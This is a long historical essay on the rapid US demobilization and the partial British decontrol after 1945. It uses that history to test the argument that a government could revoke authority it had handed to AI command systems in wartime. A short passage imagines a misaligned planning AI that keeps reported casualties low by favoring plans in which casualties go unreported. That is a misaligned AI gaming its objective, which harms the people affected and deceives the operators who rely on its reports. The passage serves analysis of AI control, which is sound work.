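# Rapid demobilization after 1945 as evidence that wartime expansion can be reversed

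## The wartime state of 1945 and the argument drawn from its end

Between mid-1945 and mid-1947 the United States cut its armed forces from 12.12 million people to 1.58 million and closed most of the agencies that had run its wartime economy. Britain also sent its soldiers home quickly, but it kept many of its economic controls for years. Economists have mostly studied the episode to learn why the depression of the 1930s did not return. It also bears on whether a state that takes on very large powers during a war can give them up afterwards. A newer form of this question is whether a government could take back military authority that it had handed to artificial intelligence (AI) systems during a war.

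Mobilization is the shift of people, industry and legal powers to wartime use. Undoing it in 1945 involved several processes that moved at different speeds. Demobilization released people from the armed forces. Reconversion returned factories, materials and workers to civilian production. Decontrol removed government orders on prices, materials, wages and rations.

### What the two governments had built

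American forces numbered about 334,000 in 1939. Conscription raised that number to more than 12 million, and in 1945 the army was still drafting some 100,000 men a month to replace the dead, the wounded and the discharged. In mid-1945, 25.75 million Americans, about 39 percent of the total labor force, were serving in the forces, working for them as civilians, or working in war industry.

From January 1942 the War Production Board (WPB) directed industry, largely by controlling who could have materials. Limitation orders barred or capped the manufacture of civilian products, and priority ratings determined which orders suppliers filled first. The Controlled Materials Plan divided steel, copper and aluminum among claimants. A refrigerator maker could have a factory, workers and customers but no lawful way to get steel. Time's *Government Swan Song*, a report on the agency's closure, put its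 staff at one time at 22,000. It also relayed the final accounting of the WPB's chairman, Julius Krug, who put the output of weapons and supplies at $186 billion over five years and said the war effort had never absorbed more than two-fifths of national output. The controls reached well beyond that two-fifths, because materials orders and price ceilings also bound firms that made nothing for the war.

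The Office of Price Administration (OPA) set maximum prices and rents and ran consumer rationing. HyperWar's *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government*, a list of the agencies as they stood at the end of 1945, traces the OPA to an executive order of April 1941. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 then made it an independent agency. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the resulting wage and price controls as the most extensive in the American economy up to that time. The National War Labor Board ruled on wage increases, and its rulings held largely because the unions had pledged not to strike during the war.

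Britain went further with labor. Under the Emergency Powers Act of May 1940, the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, could direct any person in the United Kingdom to perform any service in any place, and could fix the pay and hours. According to *Manpower*, a chapter of the British official history of the war economy, he used these powers sparingly at first and relied mainly on persuasion. From 1941 the War Cabinet also budgeted labor. Departments submitted claims, the Ministry of Labour compared the total with the number of men and women available, and ministers cut the claims to fit. The army, the largest claimant, had already received a ceiling of about 2.2 million that March. By July 1941, the ministry estimated, 49 percent of the occupied population was on government work of some kind. *Manpower* compares this with an American peak of no more than 40 percent in mid-1944, but warns that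 the two figures are not strictly comparable and that the British one may be too high.

By 1945 Britain was enforcing thousands of separate schemes under 687 Defence Regulations, according to Irving's doctoral thesis on how the controls developed after the war, *The Political Economy of State Controls in the Transition* (2012). The public mostly saw ration coupons, but the government also used import licences, allocations of fuel and raw materials, production quotas, price orders and rules that kept some workers from leaving their jobs. Irving finds that officials designed nearly all of these controls piecemeal, in response to successive crises, and very rarely thought of them as more than temporary. Many nevertheless lasted well past 1945, so the belief that a power is temporary is not a reliable guide to how long a government will keep it.

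### From the German surrender to the end of 1947

- 8 May 1945: Germany surrenders. Two days later the US War Department announces a points system for discharging soldiers, and within days the WPB lifts its limits on some 73 types of product.
- Mid-August 1945: Japan announces its surrender, which it signs on 2 September. Almost at once the War Manpower Commission drops all its controls over American workers, and the OPA stops rationing gasoline, fuel oil, processed foods and heating stoves. On 18 August President Harry Truman orders the agencies to relax their remaining controls as fast as economic stability allows.
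- End of August 1945: the WPB has scrapped the Controlled Materials Plan, most priority ratings and several hundred other orders.
- 3 November 1945: the WPB closes. A new Civilian Production Administration takes over about 60 of its orders.
- 20 December 1945: about five million British workers become free to choose their own jobs. N.Z. Press Association's *British Labour Controls*, a dispatch from London, gives a further 8.75 million as still tied to theirs wherever an Essential Work Order applies.
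- End of 1945: sugar is the only product that the United States still rations.
- January 1946: the War Department slows the rate of discharge, and American soldiers protest in Manila, Guam, France, Germany and elsewhere.
- During 1946: the United States drops most of the controls that had survived 1945, including most price ceilings.
- 31 December 1946: Truman proclaims the end of hostilities. The state of war continues in law.
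- 31 March 1947: the American draft ends. Congress brings it back in 1948.
- May 1947: David Butt, a Whitehall economist with the job of describing Britain's controls, reports that a precise account could fill a volume.
- 30 June 1947: American forces stand at just under 1.6 million.
- Second half of 1947: the American economy is again running mainly on markets. Britain is still licensing and allocating materials.

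After the war, the United States lifted production controls within weeks and demobilized its soldiers within two years. The legal emergency lasted longest. Truman ended the national emergencies declared in 1939 and 1941 only when the peace treaty with Japan took effect in 1952.

### The argument

Applied to AI, the hopeful reading of this history comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The wartime expansion of the American and British states was very large.
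2. Their governments undid it quickly once the war was over.
3. Identifiable conditions allowed them to do so.
4. Those conditions would also hold if a government had given command functions to AI systems during a war.
5. Therefore a government could revoke wartime AI authority.

The size of the expansion matters because it answers the suspicion that only small emergency measures are ever reversed, and it is the easiest premise to establish. The claim about speed is sound for American production controls but much weaker for British ones. The third premise says that certain conditions "allowed" the reversal, which must mean that it depended on them. If it would have gone ahead without them, finding the same conditions again is no evidence that another expansion could be reversed. Research on the 1940s cannot establish the fourth premise, which concerns institutions and machines that did not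 exist then. The conclusion is only that a government *could* revoke the authority, not that it would choose to.

An AI command system, in this argument, is software that recommends or makes military decisions that commanders and their staffs normally make. A headquarters staff collects reports, works out where the enemy is and what it may do next, drafts possible plans, and turns the commander's choice into orders. Software might take over some or all of these steps. It might rank targets for an officer to approve one by one, or it might assign targets and move units itself, with officers learning the result afterwards. Both arrangements count, because approval can become a formality when recommendations arrive faster than anyone can examine them. A missile's guidance computer does not count, because it carries out a decision that someone else has already made.

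A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its operators did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. Suppose that developers train a planning system to keep reported casualties low, and it learns to favor plans under which casualties go unreported. The system is pursuing the wrong aim, even though nothing has broken and no enemy has tampered with the code. Misalignment therefore differs from a malfunction and from an officer's misuse of a system that does as he tells it. The argument's premises omit misalignment. As it stands, the argument assumes that AI authority stays where the government put it until the government takes it back.

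Here, to "revoke" delegated authority means to withdraw it so that the former holder can no longer exercise it. Announcing that the authority has ended would not be enough if the system's outputs still determined where units went.

### Scale, scope, legal authority and capability

The argument works only if "undid" in the second premise and "revoke" in the conclusion refer to the same kind of change. Different kinds of change are easy to confuse in the case of 1945 because at least four different things were shrinking at once.

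Scale is how many people and how much money an activity uses. American war industry employed 11 million people in mid-1945 and 790,000 two years later. The reversal looks so dramatic because of figures like these, which are also the easiest to collect.

Scope is the range of decisions a government has effective authority to make. When the WPB scrapped the Controlled Materials Plan in August 1945, Washington stopped deciding which firms could have steel. A government can fight a large war with little change in scope by hiring soldiers and buying steel at the market price. It can also widen its scope at modest expense, since a price ceiling costs the treasury far less than an army.

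The government sometimes fully withdrew the legal authority behind its wartime decisions. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship by executive order in December 1941, and Truman ended it by another, effective 15 November 1945, according to HyperWar. Often, however, the government removed controls but kept the authority behind them. Truman's *Executive Order 9599* of 18 August 1945 told agencies to loosen their controls, but the order itself relied on four statutes, including the First and Second War Powers Acts, according to the Truman Library's text. Truman was using war powers to wind down the war economy, and the statutes remained in force after many of the controls had ended.

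Capability, meaning the trained people, equipment and working knowledge that make an activity possible, can decline before headcount does. After the German surrender, the US Army moved men due for discharge into units going home and moved others out to make room. The 28th Infantry Division turned over 20 percent of its enlisted men in one week and 46 percent of its officers in 40 days. It was still formally a division, but the reshuffling damaged the efficiency and cohesion of units like it. Capability can also survive the closure of the organization that built it. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, ceased to exist on 1 October 1945, and the State and War Departments divided its functions.

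A government that keeps its conscription law but calls nobody up has reduced the scale of conscription to zero while keeping its full legal authority. Something close to this happened at the end of 1946. Truman (1946) proclaimed that hostilities were over, although "a state of war still exists". The proclamation ended some wartime statutes but not others. Truman told reporters that only Congress could end the state of war and the emergency (Truman Library, 1946). By then most of the wartime army had gone home.

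In Britain, scale fell but the scope of labor control did not. Essential Work Orders tied workers to jobs that the government judged necessary. In a written answer in Hansard (1945), the record of Parliament, the Minister of Labour, George Isaacs, reported that the number of people under these orders rose from 8,696,000 at the end of March 1945 to 8,714,000 at the end of September. Germany and Japan both surrendered between those dates, and by the end of September Britain had begun to release its soldiers.

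The same separation could occur with an AI command system. Its scale would be the number of units that used it, and its scope the kinds of decision it made. A defense minister could quickly cancel the directive that authorized it. But if the staffs had forgotten how to plan without it, they might go on following its recommendations, and its scope would hardly change. To support the conclusion about AI, the postwar record has to show governments giving up scope and legal authority. A count of discharged soldiers cannot show this, and it cannot test the ratchet effect, the claim that government shrinks after a crisis but not to the level it would otherwise have reached.

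### What one case can establish

A single reversal is enough to refute the claim that modern states never give up wartime powers, but it leaves the likelihood of another reversal almost entirely open.

Suppose one person puts the chance that a state in this position gives up its wartime powers at 0.9, and another puts it at 0.3. The first considered the American result three times as likely as the second did, so seeing it should shift the odds between their views by a factor of three. That shift is modest, and it assumes that the case was picked without knowing how it came out, whereas people cite 1945 because the powers receded. If a case enters the discussion only when it ended in reversal, it will show a reversal whichever view is right, so it should not shift the odds at all.

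Britain is useful as a comparison with the United States but not as a second independent trial, because the two countries fought the same war as allies and won it in the same year. The United States had stopped rationing everything but sugar within five months of victory, while Britain kept many of its controls for years, so victory alone cannot explain how quickly a government gives up control.

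## How the United States and Britain released their soldiers

Britain and the United States both decided before victory to release soldiers individually, mainly by length of service, instead of sending whole units home together. This made the wait easier to accept, but it also broke up fighting units much faster than headcounts fell.

### Points in the US Army

After the First World War the US Army sent soldiers home by unit, and in 1943 many staff officers wanted to do so again. Unit release was easy to run and kept the remaining units at full strength. Colonel J. H. McCormick of the air staff recommended it that June, and thought the Army should leave the nation's social problems to civilian agencies. According to *Redeployment and Demobilization*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces (then still part of the Army), the War Department's planners rejected it because they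 expected soldiers and their families to find it unacceptable. The National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered* adds a practical objection. By 1945 the older divisions held many replacements who had arrived in the last months of fighting, and sending such a division home whole would have released those men ahead of veterans elsewhere.

The War Department announced the principle of a points system on 6 September 1944, as Schnabel (1996), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1945-1947*, records, and set the first threshold after Germany surrendered. An enlisted man earned:

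- one point for each month in the Army
- one more for each month overseas
- five for each campaign, which a battle star on his ribbon marked, and five for each decoration, including the Purple Heart for wounds
- twelve for each dependent child, up to three children

An American soldier at first needed 85 points to go home. A hypothetical corporal with 31 months in the Army, 18 of them overseas, three battle stars, a Purple Heart and a small daughter would have scored 31 + 18 + 15 + 5 + 12 = 81, too few to leave. One more medal would have raised his score to 86, which helps to explain why soldiers who had cared little for medals during the fighting began to follow the announcements closely. The corporal would have qualified when the War Department cut the threshold to 80 on 3 September 1945. A comrade with the same record but no child would have had 69 points and needed to wait for a later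 cut. The threshold fell to 70 on 1 October and to 50 by the end of the year.

Childless men resented the twelve points given for a child, and combat troops resented that clerks earned as many points for a month overseas as they did. Officers also received scores, but the Army set no discharge threshold for them and kept those it needed. The air staff had argued that a threshold would force out good officers with long service and protect mediocre ones with little.

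### Age, service and trade in Britain

Bevin announced the British scheme in the same month as the American one. It put most people into numbered groups by age and length of war service, and the groups left in order. Two months of service counted for as much as a year of age, so a man of 30 with four years' service ranked level with a man of 42 with two years' (30 + 24 = 42 + 12). Medals, wounds and children did not count, so there was less to dispute and a late citation could not change a man's place in the queue.

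Class A covered soldiers released by group. Under Class B, the British government released people out of turn because it wanted their skills, especially in building. They received three weeks' paid leave instead of eight, and the forces could recall anyone who left the job, so Class B was partly a form of labor control.

Class B was also small. Isaacs, Bevin's successor, told the Commons on 20 December that 68,097 people had been released in Class B since June, against 880,578 in Class A (Hansard, 1945). Only 2,749 of them were specialists whom the government had picked individually. Isaacs said that Class B was running at its allotted 10 percent when he last looked, but by his own tables, it was 8.9 percent of the Class A figure in November and 7.7 percent since June. Ministers were moving toward 15 percent, arguing that Class A was now leaving fast enough that nobody would suffer from the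 increase.

### The pace of release

Britain began releasing people from the forces on 18 June 1945 and had released 1,102,544 by the end of November. It released 391,086 in November alone, nearly 111,000 more than in October, and by the end of that month some 108,000 were leaving each week. The programme was to release 955,700 men by then, and the services released 955,315. The totals matched this closely partly by luck, because the Royal Air Force (RAF) was 23,992 ahead, which offset the Navy's shortfall of 21,345. The Navy was behind partly because ships reported late.

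Discharges rose more steeply in the United States. In his *Statement by the President Concerning Demobilization of the Armed Forces* (1945), which the Truman Library (1945) dates to 19 September, Truman said that daily Army discharges had risen from 4,200 to more than 15,200 in less than a month after Japan's surrender. He called this a speedup of more than 375 percent, although his two daily figures give a rise of about 260 percent. He promised that more than two million soldiers would be home by Christmas. Well over three million left the Army between the surrender and the end of the year.

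Popular and official accounts disagree about how many soldiers the Army discharged each month. The National WWII Museum says the Army discharged an average of 1.2 million a month from September to December 1945, or 4.8 million in all. But on 8 January 1946 Truman said that more than 4.75 million soldiers had passed through the Army's separation centers (Truman Library 1946). His total apparently ran from the German surrender, and Schnabel counts about 581,000 releases before Japan gave in. Even if all the rest had left between September and December, the average would have been just over a million a month. If they left between mid-August and the date of Truman's statement, the average was about 860,000. *Peace Becomes Cold War, 1945-1950*, an Army textbook from the Office of the Chief of Military History, implies a slightly lower rate, with half of eight million troops out by the end of 1945.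 The 1.2 million figure might describe the busiest month, or all the services together, but it is too high for the Army's average.

The museum's figures for the whole reduction have a different problem. They compare eight million soldiers in 1945, including the air forces, with 684,000 in July 1947, excluding them. With the air forces included, the Army fell to about 990,000. The table uses Schnabel's figures for the services and takes the air forces' strength from *Redeployment and Demobilization* and the Office of the Chief of Military History.

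| | Mid-1945 | 30 June 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Army, including air forces | 8,300,000 (peak, May) | 989,664 |
| Air forces alone | 2,282,259 | about 306,000 |
| Navy | 3,377,840 | 477,384 |
| Marine Corps | 476,709 | 92,222 |

The 1947 figures add up to about 1.56 million, slightly under the usually cited total of 1.58 million. Most of the decline came early, and the United States was down to 2.3 million people under arms by mid-September 1946, according to The Pittsburgh Press' *U.S. wartime armed force shrinks to 2,300,000 men* (1946).

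The air forces shrank at an uneven rate. They had 2,253,182 people at the end of August 1945, 888,769 at the end of December and 500,472 at the end of March 1946. The decline then nearly stopped, with 455,515 still serving at the end of June. TIME's *End of an Army*, written during the releases, had expected only 165,000 by the middle of March, so contemporary alarm is not a reliable guide to the numbers either.

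### Plans, ships and paperwork

American planning for demobilization began early and was kept fairly secret. *Bring the Boys Home* (Sharp 1976), a dissertation on the American releases, recounts how Roosevelt told the head of his planning board in 1942 that talk of demobilization might distract people from winning the war. The War Department hid the purpose of its new Special Planning Division in 1943 for the same reason. That year, an air officer underlined the word "demobilization" in a secret document in red pencil and wrote "Already!" beneath it.

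The planners' main assumption was wrong. In September 1943 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of American service heads, assumed that at least a year would separate victory over Germany from victory over Japan. The gap was 14 weeks. As late as March 1945 their staff expected no substantial releases until about six months after Germany's defeat, and more than 11 million people still in the armed forces a year after that. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, doubted that the public would accept such numbers for a war on one front. When Japan sued for peace, 14 of the 17 divisions due to go from Europe to invade Japan were already in the United States, with their men on leave. The Army had to turn a transfer of troops to the Pacific into a general release almost immediately, and it kept the planned order of release but abandoned the timetable.

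Transport limited the pace of discharge for the rest of 1945. Truman, in *Statement by the President Announcing a Reduction in the Draft*, said that the country could release as many men as available transport could bring home. Hospital patients, former prisoners and units under operational orders got berths before men due for discharge. On 6 September Fleet Admiral Ernest King authorized the Navy's combat ships to carry troops home. Operation Magic Carpet, as the Navy called it, ran until September 1946 and used battleships and aircraft carriers. The carrier *Saratoga* carried more than 3,500 soldiers on one voyage in late 1945. The air forces also flew people back from Europe and the Mediterranean in 2,192 heavy bombers.

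Soldiers who reached the United States could still face a wait before discharge. At the start of September 1945 the Army had about 22 separation centers, which could together discharge some 300,000 people a month, and about 500,000 were already waiting. The air forces responded by opening 32 centers of their own within the month. By 30 September these were discharging 3,948 people a day, though more than 10,000 men were still waiting to leave Sioux Falls airfield in South Dakota. A month later the air forces had no backlog. Paperwork had replaced shipping as the slowest step in releasing soldiers, though that would change again by January.

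### Letters, marches and strikes

Public pressure on Congress to release soldiers began with letters. Sharp describes thousands of them, some with baby pictures inside, as well as delegations from groups such as the Bring Home Daddy Clubs. The mineworkers' union wanted miners released, and college coaches wanted their football players back. Sharp finds the pressure more impressive because most of it was unorganized.

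The U.S. services kept revising their targets toward faster release. Shortly after Japan's surrender, the Army planned to shrink to 2.5 million soldiers by June 1946. By 27 September it had lowered that target to 1.95 million. The Navy had first expected to release 336,800 people by the end of 1945, but by mid-October it was discussing nearly 1.2 million. Schnabel attributes the changes to public pressure on Congress and the administration. That pressure probably explains most of them, but estimates of how many troops were needed were also falling. In September General Douglas MacArthur reported that he could occupy Japan and Korea with half the troops he had requested a month earlier.

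Nobody was seriously matching the releases to American commitments abroad. In August Congressman John Vorys asked the Joint Chiefs for a single, predictable discharge plan for all the services, and they answered that this was not their responsibility. They did ask Truman not to declare the war over, because a declaration might have obliged the services to release most enlisted men within six months.

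In early January 1946 the War Department announced that about 1,553,000 men due home over the next three months would now return over six. The Army was now short of replacements rather than ships, because it needed 50,000 men a month from the draft and was getting 37,000. *Only 50,000 A Month to Leave ETO*, Harvey's report for the soldiers' newspaper Stars and Stripes, told troops in the European theater on 5 January that return by points had ended, and that many men with scores in the fifties faced one to three more months of duty.

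Several thousand soldiers then demonstrated at Manila's City Hall, and others protested in China, England, France, Germany, Hawaii and California. Soldiers also had grievances besides the slowdown. The Concordia Memory Project's *World War II Demobilization*, a student essay that draws on soldiers' letters, reports that 4,000 men marched in Manila on Christmas Day because the Army had cancelled a ship home. Sharp calls some of the soldiers' actions close to mutinous.

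The protests did not restore the earlier rate of release. Truman defended the slowdown on 8 January as "an inescapable need of the nation". A week later General Dwight Eisenhower, who had succeeded Marshall, told members of Congress that at the earlier pace the Army would have had only volunteers left by about April, and too few of them. Soldiers did get fixed release dates that day. Everyone with 30 months' service was to be out or on a ship by 30 April, and everyone with two years' by 30 June. Commanders also had to send inspectors to hear any man who thought the Army did not need him. For the two-year men, the new date was certain but later than the late-winter release the Army had let them expect.

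Official accounts disagree about when the anger faded. Schnabel writes that public pressure declined steadily from late February. According to the Office of the Chief of Military History, it subsided only after the Army had more than halved its remaining strength in the first six months of 1946. If so, further releases did more to end the protests than any explanation from Truman or Eisenhower.

British airmen stopped work in the same month. The strikes began at Drigh Road, near Karachi, and spread to RAF stations elsewhere in India, in Ceylon and in Singapore. They are usually estimated to have involved about 50,000 men, who objected to slow release and bad living conditions. The government blamed a shortage of ships for the delays. It is hard to establish that the strikes changed the rate of release. Two months earlier, the RAF was ahead of its own programme, having released 238,692 men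 by the end of November against a target of 214,700. But the target was a worldwide total, so the RAF could meet it while men in India went on waiting, and meeting it would probably not have satisfied men who thought it too low.

### What the releases did to the units

A points system that rewards long service and combat releases the most experienced people first. The corporal with 81 points went home months before a recruit who had joined that spring. The corporal's replacement might have the right specialty on paper but had never worked with the rest of the unit, and probably wanted to leave too. TIME noted that pilots in the air forces had generally collected the most points and were "leaving in droves".

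The number of air groups, the main fighting formations of the air forces, fell from 218 at Japan's surrender to 109 by Christmas and 54 by the following June. According to *Redeployment and Demobilization*, the real loss of strength was much greater than that. In October 1945 Major General St. Clair Streett warned that the air forces might soon be no more than "a symbolic instrument of National Defense".

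Commanders on the ground reported much the same. In November the headquarters in Europe estimated that its forces could mount an offensive only for a limited period, at less than half their wartime efficiency, and its chief of staff thought even that "frankly optimistic". MacArthur's staff put its ground forces at somewhat less than half their wartime efficiency and its air units lower still. The officers who made these estimates had reason to want a larger peacetime force, so the list of forces available in an emergency is better evidence. In March 1946 the Joint Chiefs told Truman that they had six infantry divisions in Europe, all in reduced condition, for a possible clash with Yugoslavia over the Italian border region of Venezia Giulia. Reinforcing them fully would have taken every division in the reserve at home.

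In Germany, the Army had intended to hold its occupation zone with a large body of troops (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2026), but the loss of personnel pushed it toward a police-type occupation with a mobile constabulary of 38,000. Secretary of State James Byrnes wrote that his critics "wanted me to speak loudly and carry a twig," complaining that some of those who most wanted him to be firm with the Soviet Union also shouted loudest for demobilization.

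Sharp argues that the danger was smaller than such men feared, because the Soviet Union had troubles too, many of them caused by its own rapid demobilization. He may well be right, but a smaller threat did not make the American units any more ready to fight.

### How far willingness explains the result

Demobilization was probably easy in large part because the people in the forces wanted to leave. The government did not have to force anyone out of the Army, and when it slowed the releases, soldiers pushed it to go faster. Senior officers had more reason to resist. Vorys reported that his constituents and servicemen suspected officers of keeping troops in uniform to protect their own rank. But Marshall publicly supported the fastest possible release even while he warned that it had become "disintegration". The soldiers' eagerness also depended on having civilian lives to go back to, and most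 veterans did find work.

Soldiers wanted to go home, but governments still had to transport them across the Pacific, get them through a separation center with half a million people in the queue, and decide who should go first. Governments also had to keep enough trained people for the occupations, and the soldiers' wish to leave made this harder. The United States kept drafting men so that it could release others, and Britain kept conscription.

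Earlier American wars suggest that rapid demobilization did not require years of preparation. In 1865 the government apparently gave no thought to releasing the Union army until after Lee's surrender. It still discharged more than 600,000 of about a million men by early August, and many others walked away. In 1918 the War Department did not think seriously about the problem until October, a month before the armistice, yet the Army released more than 2.7 million men by the following July. The main benefit of preparation in 1945 was an order of release that, by Sharp's account, most servicemen seem to have considered fair, despite the complaints.

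But the soldiers wanted to leave in 1865, 1918 and 1945. None of these cases shows how a government would have fared if its army had preferred to stay, so they cannot establish how much of the reversal depended on the soldiers' consent.

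## How the War Production Board was closed

Many officials of the War Production Board had left private firms to work there and, like soldiers, wanted to go back in 1945. The board's chairman, Julius Krug, urged Congress to wind it up quickly. It closed on 3 November, but all its powers passed immediately to a new agency. Most of the loosening of controls had happened some two months earlier.

### From a priority rating to a ton of steel

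The board left the buying of weapons to the Army, the Navy and other purchasing agencies. Its control over materials rested on the Second War Powers Act, which let it decide which orders a supplier had to fill first and who could get scarce goods.

At first the government relied on priority ratings to decide which orders were filled first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996) describes how this system broke down. Officials could not be blamed for delays on a contract they had rated A-1, the top rating, so they gave out A-1 freely, and contractors passed it on to their own suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and later it added higher ratings still. A top rating came to do little more than let a firm compete for steel with other firms that also had top ratings.

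The first limitation order, or L order, cut car production, which saved metal and freed the car plants for war work. Materials orders, or M orders, governed who could have a material and sometimes what they could do with it. One barred deliveries of iron or steel for use in a long list of civilian goods. According to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), the board issued about 2,700 orders, regulations and amendments that year. Firms and individuals appealed 142,068 times, with 64,655 of the appeals concerning a single order that rationed telephones. The board's industry divisions granted or recommended relief in about half of all cases. Anyone who deliberately broke the rules could face prosecution, but the board could also cut off an offender's materials for a time.

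The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942 and made fully compulsory in July 1943, replaced the queue with a ration for steel, copper and aluminum. Suppose that the Navy wanted landing craft. The steel would have reached them in this way:

1. The Navy told the board how much steel it needed, and the other claimants did the same. By 1944 there were 13 of them, including the War Department, the Maritime Commission and an office for civilian needs.
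2. The board's Requirements Committee compared the total with what the mills were likely to produce, and cut the claims to fit. In one quarter the claimants asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, which was more than the expected supply.
3. The Navy divided its share among its shipyards and gave each an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket.
4. A shipyard passed part of its allotment to the firm that made its winches, and that firm passed part of it to its own suppliers.
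5. Each firm put the number on its order to a steel mill. The mill filled the order and reported the shipment to the board.

Makers of electric motors like the one in the winch, by contrast, got their steel directly from the board, because they sold to so many kinds of customer that it was impractical to trace each motor back to a ship or a tank.

In 1944 the military agencies received about 55 percent of the carbon steel and 78 percent of the aluminum. The Office of Civilian Requirements received less than 1.5 percent of the carbon steel, although other claimants represented railways, farms and housing. Gordon (1946), in *Government Controls in War and Peace*, writes that at the peak of the war the government largely directed what a typical manufacturer made, what materials he used, which customers he supplied and what he charged.

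Landon-Lane and Rockoff nevertheless see the Controlled Materials Plan as a retreat from central planning. Under its predecessor, the Production Requirements Plan, the board tried to set each large plant's supply of a long list of materials. The new plan covered only three metals and left contractors to divide their allotments among their suppliers. They also doubt that the new plan explains much of America's output, because it came too late. *Postlude to War*, part of an official history of the wartime administration, supports them on the timing, since it puts the peak of munitions production late in 1943, only a few months after the plan became compulsory. If they are right, firms were already doing much of the coordination themselves, and the board had less control to give up in August 1945 than its reputation suggests. Their argument does not cover the limitation orders, which kept firms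 from making cars.

### The quarrel over starting early

By the end of 1943 some metals were becoming plentiful, and that December the government announced the closure of four aluminum production lines. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman and a former Sears executive, wanted factories that had run out of war work to start making civilian goods before the war ended.

In June 1944 he announced a program that let manufacturers build one working model of any product they planned to sell after the war, buy machine tools for civilian production, and use aluminum and magnesium in essential goods when workers were available. The program also included "spot authorization", under which the board's regional offices could allow an individual plant to make civilian goods from spare materials.

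The Army appealed to James Byrnes, then Director of War Mobilization. Byrnes approved the program but delayed spot authorization until 15 August, and he required local committees to first consider whether a plant's civilian work would take labor from war production. Nelson had wide public support, including from Senator James Mead, whose committee investigated the war effort. But one of his vice chairmen, Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric, opposed him, and the services asked Roosevelt to remove him. Nelson agreed to go on a mission to China at Roosevelt's request. Wilson soon resigned as well, and Krug took over.

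The services had some reasonable arguments. Monthly munitions output fell short of its schedule until March 1945, and civilian plants would compete for the same workers. The services also worried that morale at home and at the front would suffer if civilian production grew while men were still fighting. *Postlude to War* replies that military supplies were never inadequate. The history is not neutral, though. An earlier part, *Full Tide of War*, says men could become "passionate, tricky, and ill-balanced" out of loyalty to their own supply programs.

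Krug kept Nelson's spot authorization program, and the first plants resumed civilian work under it in early September. In November he refused the armed services' demand to suspend it for three months. But the fighting in Europe was proving harder than expected, and munitions schedules, which had fallen for most of the year, rose sharply in November and again in December. By December spot authorization had practically stopped, and the board did not revive it until April 1945.

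The War Production Board later regretted that cutbacks, and the threat of more, had dispersed workers whom it could not quickly reassemble. The services themselves made those cutbacks when they cancelled contracts, so the loss of workers does little to support the Army's case. Spot authorization was partly meant to keep workers at the plants with cancelled contracts until new military orders arrived.

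The dispute over production controls was mainly about when to lift them. According to *Postlude to War*, there was never any significant controversy over how far to decontrol production once both Germany and Japan had lost, because everyone expected the removal to be sweeping. This somewhat overstates the agreement. By November 1944 Chester Bowles, who headed the OPA, was already disagreeing with the board's chief counsel about the scope of the board's legal powers (Bernstein 1965, *The Removal of War Production Board Controls on Business, 1944–1946*). The Army objected to early reconversion, but not because it wanted to keep the controls in peacetime, so the dispute is weak evidence about what would have happened if the military had wanted to keep them permanently.

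### August 1945

Most of the war agencies had kept plans for removing controls ready since the autumn of 1944. Much of the planning for production concerned the period between victory over Germany and victory over Japan, when a smaller war program would allow a gradual return to civilian work. The Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion's *The Road to Tokyo and Beyond* (1945), dated 1 July, still projected munitions output at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in mid-1946. It forecast that the first new cars and refrigerators would reach dealers within six months, but only in small numbers. The board had lifted many limits since the German surrender, but firms could use this freedom only if they found materials that the war program did not need.

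Bowles wanted the board to keep steering materials toward cheap goods after the war. A price ceiling on shirts does little for poorer families if the mills prefer to weave cloth for expensive shirts. Krug thought the board's authority covered only war production, and that another agency should do this if anyone did. According to Bernstein, the advisory board of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion urged the office on 7 August to order the War Production Board to cooperate with the OPA on low-priced goods.

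Truman wrote to Krug two days later. The letter, which the Truman Library (1945) reproduces, asked the board to continue five things for the present:

- a drive to increase the output of scarce materials
- limits on products for which there were not yet enough materials
- control of inventories, to prevent hoarding
- priority help for firms held up by a bottleneck
- allocation of scarce materials to low-priced goods

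Truman added that the board should lift these controls as soon as they were no longer necessary. He also hoped its staff would stay, because "their work is not yet done."

Within a week Japan had announced its surrender. Truman's order of 18 August called for both speed and economic stability, so Krug and Bowles could each cite it in support of his position. Krug acted first, and by the end of the month the board had revoked most of its orders. Seven national business organizations, including the Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, applauded him.

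The board revoked most of its control orders, but the exact number is uncertain. A newspaper of the time reported that the board had removed all but 40 of its 400 controls. *Postlude to War* gives only round figures, with "several hundred control orders" revoked by the end of August and some 60 passed on to the successor agency in November. The board was still removing controls in September, so the newspaper's figure of 40 is probably too low, unless it refers to something other than orders.

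Some revocations left a market partly controlled. On 21 August, according to *Lumber Control L-335 Revoked*, a notice in a trade magazine, the board revoked every direction under its main lumber order except a new one. That direction allowed sawmills to sell to anybody, as long as the sale did not interfere with a certified order. Builders could now buy lumber without a rating, but certified buyers still had priority.

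Time reported that Krug put civilian production in August at 51 percent of the 1939 monthly average and predicted it would reach 153 percent by December. In September the board also lifted L-41, its restriction on construction, and Bernstein argues that lifting it fed inflation.

### The same powers under another name

Krug resigned on 25 September, and in his reply Truman (1945) called the results of Krug's time in charge "little short of miraculous." On 4 October Truman signed Executive Order 9638, which abolished the board at the close of business on 3 November. The order (Truman Library, *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*) transferred all of the board's functions and powers to a new Civilian Production Administration, along with its records, property, funds and employees, except the chairman and other members of the board. Existing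 regulations and orders remained in force unless they conflicted with the new order or someone with proper authority amended them.

A textile mill that was subject to one of the surviving orders on Friday 2 November was still subject to it on Monday, and was probably dealing with the same officials.

The order named six uses for the transferred powers. Five repeat Truman's letter of 9 August almost word for word, and the sixth is to help relief shipments and other essential exports. Krug had doubted that the board could lawfully allocate materials for civilian purposes in peacetime, but the order made this a stated purpose of the board's successor. The order also directed the new agency to use its powers to bring about an industry free from wartime controls. Its administrator could end any function he thought was no longer in the national interest, and he had to take steps toward liquidating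 the agency, though the order set no date for this. *War Production Board*, an encyclopedia article, adds that the government later consolidated the new agency with others in an Office of Temporary Controls.

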